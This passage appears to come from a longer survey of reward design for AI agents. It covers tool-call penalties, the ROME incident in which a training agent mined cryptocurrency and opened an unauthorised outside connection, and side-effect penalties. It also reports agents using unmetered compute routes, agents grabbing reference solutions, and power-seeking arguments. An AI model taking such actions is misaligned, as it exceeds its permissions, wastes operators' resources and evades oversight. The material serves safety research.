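### Fixed charges, relative charges and caps

A fixed charge is simple and doesn't become stricter as the model improves, but it doesn't account for how many calls a question needs. Fang and Sun argue that a charge high enough to stop needless calls on easy questions can also suppress useful ones on hard questions. One compromise is to charge only for calls beyond an allowance, which leaves the calls within it unpriced. *ToolVision* (2026) charges 0.05 for each call after the sixth. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the allowance by task, so that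 a task whose reference solution takes four calls has an allowance of six.

As with length penalties, GRPO magnifies even a small penalty on tool calls when every answer in a group is right, so training pushes hard against right answers that used more calls than average. Fang and Sun call this "sign reversal" and attribute unstable training to it. But the penalty is meant to favor answers with fewer calls, so the size of the push seems more of a problem than its sign.

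They compute separate advantages for accuracy and for tool calls. They limit the tool-call advantage and apply it only to correct answers on questions that the model gets right more than a fifth of the time. Their 7B model's calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder AMC competition problems, it made 29% fewer calls, but its accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

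Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, measure calls against the shortest success, like OTC, but weaken the charge on hard questions. They also forbid tools in at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question, which gives training some evidence of what the model can do alone. A right answer earns

d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

where d is the share of attempts that failed. With two extra calls, a right answer earns 0.24 if 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, but 0.89 if only two did.

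Compared with plain GRPO, the paper's 7B model made 28% fewer calls on knowledge questions and scored higher. On GSM8K it still made 1.01 calls per problem, down from 1.08, although the untrained model solved 90% of these problems without any tool. The paper counts an attempt without tools as if it had made the minimum number of calls, which suggests that the minimum is taken only over attempts that used tools. If so, the first call would carry no penalty, which would explain why the model kept making it.

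A hard cap on tool calls limits the worst cases but gives a model no reason to use fewer calls than it allows. Chen and colleagues add that a cap cuts off valid solutions to long problems and that these sudden endings make training less stable. The table compares the reward for a correct answer under each scheme, excluding bonuses for anything else.

| Scheme | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
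| Zeng and colleagues: 0.05 per call | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| *ToolVision*: 0.05 per call after the sixth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues: half the attempts right, shortest uses 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Ye and colleagues: budget of 4, all evidence found | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Cap of 5 calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | cut off |

All five schemes treat a cheap lookup and an expensive search alike. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool its own cost and decides which tools to offer an agent before it starts. In the simplest version of the rule, a tool is worth adding if the value it adds, divided by its cost, exceeds a threshold. A tool that adds 0.3 at a cost of 3 would rank below one that adds 0.2 at a cost of 1. In a simulated retail job, the method offered the agent 37% fewer tools, with about the same success.

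### Paying for calls

Some designers do the reverse and reward tool use. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, trained models to solve competition problems by writing and running code. A right answer that used code earned 1 plus a bonus:

bonus = 0.1 + 0.01 × number of calls, up to a maximum of 1

An answer that used 27 tool calls earned a reward of 1.37, and one that used 31 earned 1.41. The bonus kept growing up to 90 calls, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an incentive for efficient use.

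Calls rose only from 27 to 31 per problem during training, even as the limit went from 48 to 96. Over the same period, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 89.8% on AIME 2024 and from 72.2% to 84.7% on AIME 2025. The bonus of a hundredth of a point per call is a weak incentive. At 27 calls, one more raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than about 0.7%. Luo and colleagues also raised the limit on length, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to the bonus alone.

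Encouraging tool calls early in training can be useful. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained only on accuracy stayed at about one call per image question, so overuse doesn't always follow when calls carry no penalty. Rewarding tool use first raised this to between three and five calls, and the model continued to call tools more often after that reward ended. But when the early reward covered any call, useful or not, the model made many redundant ones.

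Calls can also replace a more expensive input, generated text. Luo and colleagues found that models that could run code were more accurate and wrote about 14% fewer tokens than models that did all their working in text. A charge on calls alone could lead models to do that work in text again. This did not happen in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where the 9B model at low effort made fewer calls and also wrote 45% fewer tokens. But their tasks were mostly lookups, and a model can't replace a missing web page by writing more.

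## An agent that used its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency

A single tool call can start a program that runs for hours on expensive hardware. A reward that doesn't penalize tool calls usually doesn't penalize the programs they start either. In December 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported an extreme case in *Let It Flow*, a technical report on a coding agent called ROME. Without being asked, an agent had used the project's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing huge amounts of calculation in exchange for digital coins.

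### Firewall alerts and training logs

ROME is a language model with 30 billion parameters that fixes bugs, sets up software and writes tests, mainly through a command-line terminal. Each training task comes with a description, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the finished code works. For the reinforcement-learning stage, the team picked about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty. An attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed every unit test, and the published reward has no term for computing time.

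Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like mining, and some looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times in more than one run. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent making the calls that led to the traffic.

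The team concluded that the agent had diverted computing power from training to mining, which raised their costs. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the system. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

### Missing numbers and a second version

The account of the incident is about a page long and leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. It includes no full logs, no count of the episodes with mining and no estimate of the processor time lost. The team mentions a statistical analysis of the logs but gives no figures from it in this account. The account also does not compare the rewards of episodes with and without mining, which would help show whether mining ever increased the agent's reward.

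It isn't clear which model did the mining. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) and The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) both name ROME, but the team's account refers only to "the agent". The account appears in a chapter on collecting training data. To collect it, the team had agents running on several language models attempt tasks and recorded the results. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's reward can't explain it. But the team also consulted reinforcement-learning records and blamed reinforcement learning for the behaviour, which suggests that the model was in training.

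A post on X in March 2026, which readers attributed to Alibaba, gave a less alarming account. In it, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious program to find. According to the post, monitoring caught this immediately and nothing left the sandbox.

The post's account is hard to reconcile with *Let It Flow*, which reports that the violations recurred, that the team first looked for an intruder, and that the agent acted outside its intended sandbox. The post may describe only one of several episodes. If the post is accurate, the task in that episode was closely related to mining, because unexplained processor use is a typical sign of a hidden miner.

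### Mining as a means to another goal

The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action is normally a means to something else, while a side effect serves no purpose. Semafor connected the incident with an old warning about "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.

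Money and computing power are useful for curing diseases, winning at chess or making paperclips, so capable agents with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire them. They would also have a reason to stay switched on. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can go left to one final state, or right to a junction that leads to three others. If each of the four final states gets a random reward, the best one is on the right three times out of four. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to go right, even though none of them rewards having more options. The theorems extend this result to larger environments with suitable symmetries, but they concern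 optimal policies and don't establish that training will find one.

They also concern what is true of most reward functions, whereas a coding agent trains on a particular one. Under ROME's reward, mining could help only if the agent could turn the coins into passed unit tests. Suppose eight graphics processors each earn $1 a day from mining. In ten minutes they would earn about six cents, which would be of little use in fixing a bug. Money that arrived after the episode ended could not affect that episode's reward.

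Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to achieve a higher score, but nothing in the team's account supports this. More plausibly, the model could have learned, from text or earlier training, a general habit of acquiring resources and applied it where it was useless.

### Commands copied from training text

Live Science also suggests that the training data may have included material on mining, which seems likely. The team selected about a million public code repositories as a source of training data and collected terminal sessions from developer forums, including some on system administration. Instructions for installing mining software are easy to find online. A model using a terminal on a machine with powerful graphics processors might occasionally produce them, as it might any other sequence of commands from its training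 data.

Training would do little to remove such a habit. ROME's training method divides each attempt into chunks, most of which end in a tool call. In a successful attempt, a chunk with n more chunks after it gets the credit

γⁿ × reward

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.95, the reward is 1, and the agent can fix a bug in ten more chunks. If it starts on the bug now, the current chunk gets a credit of 0.95⁹, or 0.63. If it uses the current chunk to start a miner and then fixes the bug, that chunk gets 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The discount therefore acts as a small charge for the extra call, but it is the same whether the miner runs for a minute or all night.

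A difference of 0.03 is easy to miss when passing or failing the tests changes the reward by much more, and a rare command gives training few chances to notice it. Mining of this kind would be indifferent overuse, like the extra nitrogen that did nothing for the maize. (The agent may have trained with an earlier version of the method, since the team used data inspired by the incident in later training.)

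### A security fault blamed on the model

Trend Micro, a security company, has described criminal groups that targeted Alibaba Cloud servers, disabled the security software and installed a miner. An outsider, or an employee with access, could have done something similar on the training servers. The team's comparison of timestamps makes a break-in unrelated to the agent unlikely, and the logs of the agent's own calls are stronger evidence against one.

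An outsider could still have used the agent to mine cryptocurrency. Coding agents read public files and install software packages, either of which can contain hidden instructions or a concealed miner. The logs would then record the agent making tool calls at the same time as the suspicious traffic. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a Chinese cybersecurity agency's warning that malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running mining software. Although the task prompts didn't mention mining, the instruction could have been in a file.

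The full logs would probably settle the matter. The table lists what to look for.

| Evidence | If mining was a means to a goal | If the model copied it from text | If an outsider caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's written reasoning before the command | A planned use for the money or computing power | No reason, or one unrelated to money | A reference to a file or package |
| Account receiving the coins | One the agent could spend from | An invented address or one from a tutorial | One that an attacker controls |
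| Frequency during training | Rises if mining helps the agent succeed | Stays low or drifts | Depends on which files the tasks include |
| Same tasks repeated with clean files | Mining recurs | Mining recurs now and then | Mining stops |

No single row would be conclusive. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its actions, for example, and a copied habit could become more common by chance. On the published evidence, copying seems the most likely explanation, partly because it could explain the mining even if the mining brought no benefit. It also fits the post on X, in which the task could have prompted the mining. But the evidence is thin, and an outsider's instruction remains a real possibility.

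### What a price on computing would have changed

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.02 for each hour of processor time. A bug fix that takes half an hour earns 0.99. If the agent also mines on eight processors for two hours, it uses another 16 processor-hours and earns 0.67. That difference is easily large enough to affect training, provided that mining occurred in enough attempts. As with nitrogen, a very small penalty could be enough if the mining earned the agent nothing.

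The charge of 0.02 per hour of processor time would hardly deter the unauthorised connection. A connection that took a thousandth of an hour would lower the reward by 0.00002, although a company might worry about it far more than about the electricity used for mining. A charge suits an input that is useful in moderation, such as nitrogen or the tool calls that agents overuse in ordinary tasks. This agent had no permission to mine or connect to outside computers at all, and an agent that gains enough from a forbidden act will still do it despite the charge.

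It would also be difficult to set the right price for processor time. In the system that the team describes, many processors are underused while the slowest attempts finish, and the system can then switch some of them to updating the model. Mining on an idle processor mostly wastes electricity, but mining on one needed for training delays the whole project. A flat hourly price would be too high for idle processors or too low for needed ones.

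A reward penalty for computing also works only on computing that someone measures. In *RSIGym* (2026), an AI agent with a metered budget used an unmetered route to other models, making 15 requests worth about six cents before a monitoring agent raised the alarm and the researchers stopped the run. A penalty that counted only processor time inside the sandbox would have the same weakness, because an agent could avoid it by using processors outside.

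Developers can restrict access instead. The coding agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) learned during training to obtain the reference solutions instead of solving the tasks, so the developers blocked access to those solutions. For a bug-fixing agent, the equivalent would be a sandbox with no graphics processors or outside connections unless the task needs them. The computer system, rather than the reward, would then enforce a cap of zero. The mining agent's team had sandbox software that can restrict each task's network access, but their account doesn't explain whether those restrictions were in force at the time or, if so, how the agent got around them.

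### Training data on safety and control

The team's main published response was to create more training data. They sorted the problems in their logs into three groups, namely harmful actions, disobeying limits set by people, and behaviour that is deceptive or hard to audit. They bought some scenarios of each kind and generated others, and built a system that adds hazards to otherwise ordinary tasks. For example, an agent editing code might come under pressure to change protected system files as a shortcut. The hazards can be in the prompt, in the code the agent works on or in the tools it uses.

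For these tasks, the team produced example solutions that avoid the hazards, to use in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Imitating safe solutions can make safe actions more likely without anyone explicitly penalising unsafe ones. The post on X promised to use the mining episode as a negative example in future reinforcement learning, which is closer to a penalty. That would discourage mining directly, but not necessarily other unauthorised uses of the same processors.

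Planted hazards test whether an agent resists a bad instruction or a tempting shortcut, but in the mining episodes, as the team describes them, nothing in the task prompted the agent to misbehave. The team doesn't say in its account whether the mining stopped after the new training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the team placed tighter restrictions on the model, but the team's account describes only the new data.

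## Proposals for costs the designer did not foresee

Designers can penalize or cap the use of an input only if they have identified it, and few designers of a bug-fixing agent would think of cryptocurrency mining. Researchers have proposed several methods that don't require a complete list of inputs. An agent can treat its reward as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants, or lose reward for changing its environment, whatever the change. Designers can also audit a reward before training or have a language model revise it.

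### The written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes the reward with maps of dirt and grass in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and drives straight into it if it takes her reward literally.

Their alternative assumes that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

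chance that Alice writes this reward ∝ e^(β × V)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the value, by Alice's true standards, of the behaviour that the reward produces on those maps, and β is larger for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

If Alice cared more about grass, her reward would have produced worse routes by her own standards, so the reward is evidence of how much she cares about grass. But no route on her maps crosses lava, so V doesn't depend on what she thinks of lava, and seeing the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about it.

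Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and considers three values for a square of lava equally likely. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes 10.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −16 | −6 | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make the robot cautious, because a robot that maximised the average of the plausible rewards would still go through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it cautious by having it plan for the worst case among those rewards.

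In their simulated grid, where 5% of the test map was lava, such robots ran into lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava sensor and saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like the target.

A drawback is that the robot avoids anything new. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold, the table would be the same and the robot would still take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases.

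Inverse reward design has a more serious problem with unpriced inputs. It assumes that the reward is correct for the training environment, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The agent with free nitrogen overused it in the simulator it trained on. A skilful designer who cared about nitrogen would be unlikely to have written a reward with that result, so the formula implies that nitrogen really is free. Inverse reward design can protect against a cost that was absent from training, but not against one that was present but that the designer forgot to price.

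Later versions require more input from the designer or make weaker assumptions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then use all of these rewards to infer a common one. They tested this with users on a grid and on motion planning for a robot with seven degrees of freedom. The original method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, while *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) needs only a set of candidate rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible.

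A more recent method, presented in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), reduces the reward where the agent's value estimates differ or where the annotators who scored its behaviour disagree. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grids and simulated robots. However, the annotators were synthetic, and the method relies on the assumption that errors in the reward are largest where there is disagreement. If all the annotators forgot to account for the price of nitrogen, disagreement between them would not reveal the omission.

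### Penalising what becomes unreachable

Leaving everything else untouched provably prevents harm in an idealised model, but only if the agent knows what "everything else" includes. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the list by measuring how much an agent closes off:

new reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state in which the agent had done nothing. For every possible state of the world, it asks how easily the agent could get there. This reachability is 1 for a state the agent is already in, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 for a state it can never reach. Then

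deviation = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it brings a large penalty although nobody mentioned vases.

Relative reachability averages over all states, so it can distinguish between actions that a simpler penalty treats as equally bad. The simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which it can never recover the box. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simpler penalty is at its maximum both times and the agent takes the shorter route, which pushes the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalises that push more because it rules out more states, so the agent pushes the box aside.

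Krakovna and colleagues did not test an input that gets used up, but their formula is easy to apply to the maize field. If the state of the field is just the total nitrogen applied so far, from 0 to 25,600 kg in steps of 40 kg, there are 641 states. Nobody can take nitrogen back out, so each extra 40 kg puts one more state permanently out of reach. If reachability is either 1 or 0 and we ignore the harvest deadline, the penalty is β ÷ 641 for every 40 kg, even though nobody specified a penalty for nitrogen.

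However, the method doesn't determine how large the price should be. With rewards in dollars, a β of about 256 amounts to one cent per kilogram, which is enough to stop overuse that makes no difference to a perfect optimiser's reward. Matching the market price of $0.79 per kilogram takes a β of about 20,000. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, but choosing those weights would involve much of the same work as writing a price list.

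### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues tested three.

| Baseline | The penalty measures change from | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at the start of the episode | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Saves a vase, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
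| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | None |

In the sushi restaurant example, the agent stops the diner from eating because the meal is an irreversible change. In the vase example, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline for as long as it stays intact. Stepwise inaction avoids both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for the same reasons.

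Stepwise inaction can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt, so the agent is not penalized. Simulating what happens if the agent does nothing afterwards fixes this, but it requires a good simulator. The nitrogen left in the soil at Zaragoza could cause similar delayed damage.

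Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the baseline then already includes the crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. The baseline is easier to choose for fertiliser, since doing nothing uses none, than for insulin, since a patient left without any would soon be ill.

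### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced stepwise inaction as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. Instead of asking which states an agent can still reach, it asks how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = sum over the goals of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ sum over the goals of Q(nothing)

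Q is the best return the agent could get on that goal after taking the action, or after doing nothing for one step. The goals can be random reward functions. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough in one of their tests. A box stuck in a corner limits what an agent can do for almost any goal, so a random sample is likely to include goals that the stuck box affects.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because an agent that does so can pursue every goal better than one that someone turns off. In five small gridworlds, the full method finished the task or allowed the shutdown without side effects every time. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed three of the five tests, and an agent with no penalty passed two.

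*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It can easily disturb the green cells, but doing so does not affect the reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares these agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

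| Task | Disturbance of green cells | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, on every cell that differs from its starting value, protected the green cells better in two of the three tasks where nothing appeared at random. In the fourth task, where things did appear at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The attainable-utility results come from levels the agents had trained on. Agents tended to cause more disturbance when the levels were more varied, but still less than agents without the attainable-utility penalty.

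*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that both kinds of penalty protect the agent's own future options. If nitrate from a field gets into a town's drinking water, the town is worse off, but a farming agent can still do everything it could before. The penalty would count this harm only if some of the states or goals in its calculation depended on the water.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

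The penalty must be strong enough to change the agent's behavior, but not so strong that the agent stops pursuing its goal. In the small gridworlds, reaching the target ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any other goal. The penalty then equals the sum it is divided by, so the ratio is 1 and reaching the target earns 1 − λ. At the usual λ of 0.67 that is 0.33, but at any λ above 1 it is negative and the agent never finishes. In SafeLife, raising the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

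*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case of a penalty with no outcome reward, and task success fell to zero in every run. It recommends letting the outcome reward drive the task, penalising the agent only for what it does and not for what it fails to do, and pairing each penalty with credit for doing the right thing instead.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 on each task and kept the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences. A real designer would not have that score, and the same problem applies to the penalties in *Correlated Proxies*.

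Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the strength adjust itself. A language model rates the possible actions in a text-based adventure game, and five smaller models rate the same actions for concerns such as harm and honesty. The system picks the action with the highest

usefulness − λ × sum of |rating of the action − rating of the safest action|

After each step, λ changes by 0.1 × (avoidable ethical violations − target). With a target of 0.10, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. The same kind of rule can find the shadow price of a nitrogen cap.

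| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

These are averages over ten runs of one game, so the small difference in reward between the first two rows could be chance. The penalty works on existing language models without retraining them, so it applies well beyond gridworlds. But the rule for setting λ, the penalty's strength, needs a count of violations after each step, so someone must again list what counts as a violation.

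### What a reward implies before training

A designer can also look for missing costs before training anything. Knox and colleagues did this for published self-driving rewards when they compared a drive that ends in a crash with a car that stays parked. The same comparison gives an exchange rate between good and bad outcomes. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a completed trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of a crash, driving beats parking when

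10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p > 0, so p < 1/6

The reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. This is clearly absurd, although a penalty of −50 might have looked severe on its own.

An input's exchange rate is the most of it that can be used to gain one more unit of the result without lowering the reward. For the maize reward at normal prices, that is 0.2 kg of nitrogen per additional kilogram of maize. With the nitrogen weight at zero, there is no maximum, and using a thousand tonnes of nitrogen to grow one extra kernel would still raise the reward.

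The test will reveal a zero weight on any input that someone asks about. A good way to find the maize agent's inputs is to go through its actions. Each action sets a dose of nitrogen and an amount of water, so there are two exchange rates to check. An agent with a command line has no such short list of inputs, and an audit of its reward would probably have missed cryptocurrency mining.

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) shows the effect of removing the penalty for severe toxic reactions from the reward of an agent that chooses doses in simulated drug trials. The agent's goal is to find the highest dose patients can tolerate. With a small penalty, it picked the right dose in 56.1% of trials, with an average of 6.5 severe reactions per trial. Without the penalty, it was right in about 60% of trials but caused 9.1 to 9.8 reactions per trial, a change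 that would look like an improvement to someone who checked only accuracy. This implies roughly 60 to 100 extra toxic reactions for each additional trial that finds the right dose. The reward encourages this overuse because bolder doses give the agent more information.

### How experts write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write rewards for a small gridworld. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty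 or not.

Although the task is simple, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranking seems sensible, but the agent maximizes the total over time. Suppose the agent starts at the water and the food is nine steps away. If it is lucky, it reaches the food without getting thirsty (2.7 points), eats for ten steps (10 points) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9 points), for a total of 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns up to 8.4 points, so the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

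An exchange-rate test would have revealed this problem because it compares whole courses of action. But 83% of participants chose their reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the same reward led to an average score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A missing penalty on an input may go unnoticed for the same reason. A designer who tests a reward with an algorithm that learns moderate doses has no reason to suspect that another would learn to apply tonnes of the input.

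Trial and error corrects only the faults a designer notices. In this study, everyone knew the true measure of success and could check it after each attempt. But a designer who checks only the harvest could revise the maize reward many times without ever adding a penalty for nitrogen use.

### Language models that revise rewards

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In 2023 a system called Eureka had a language model write several reward functions as code, trained an agent on each, and gave the model statistics on the best one so that it could write better versions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses video. It splits a written instruction into subtasks, writes four or eight candidate rewards, and trains an agent on each. A model that can interpret images then uses video of the results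 to score every subtask and explain what went wrong. The system revises the subtasks and the code in response, and goes through five such rounds.

In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. After the early rounds, the robot always delivered the package, but did so by leaning its torso on it. The video model detected that the hands were barely touching the package. The system rewrote the subtask to require both hands and changed the code so that forward movement earned no reward without contact from both. A separate language model rated how well the robot followed the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the five rounds.

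| Tasks | Author of the reward | Followed the instruction | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | People | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On the humanoid tasks, human-written rewards mostly failed. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards completed more of these tasks than those trained on the Reward Design Agent's, but sometimes by throwing or kicking the package. Such shortcuts resemble the effect of a missing cost term, because nothing in the reward code penalized rough handling. All of these results come from simulation, although Lee and colleagues mention later work that applies Eureka's approach in real-world experiments. The method also requires a lot of computation, since five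 rounds with eight candidates each mean 40 training runs for one humanoid task.

The Reward Design Agent can detect a cost that the instruction implies but the code leaves out. It is less clear whether it would detect one that the instruction also omits. The video model scores subtasks drawn from the instruction. The number of subtasks stays fixed after the instruction is first split, so a new concern can enter only through a reworded subtask or an extra term in the code.

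Many inputs are also invisible on video. A field with 20 tonnes of nitrogen might look much like any other, especially in a simulator that lets the crop grow normally, and processor time doesn't show at all. Eureka's statistics cover success, the total reward and each of its components, so they leave out any input that the reward omits. A better report to the language model would list everything the agent used, whether or not the reward includes it. A model given the figure "19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare" would probably recognise the problem at once, but Lee and colleagues did not test such a report.
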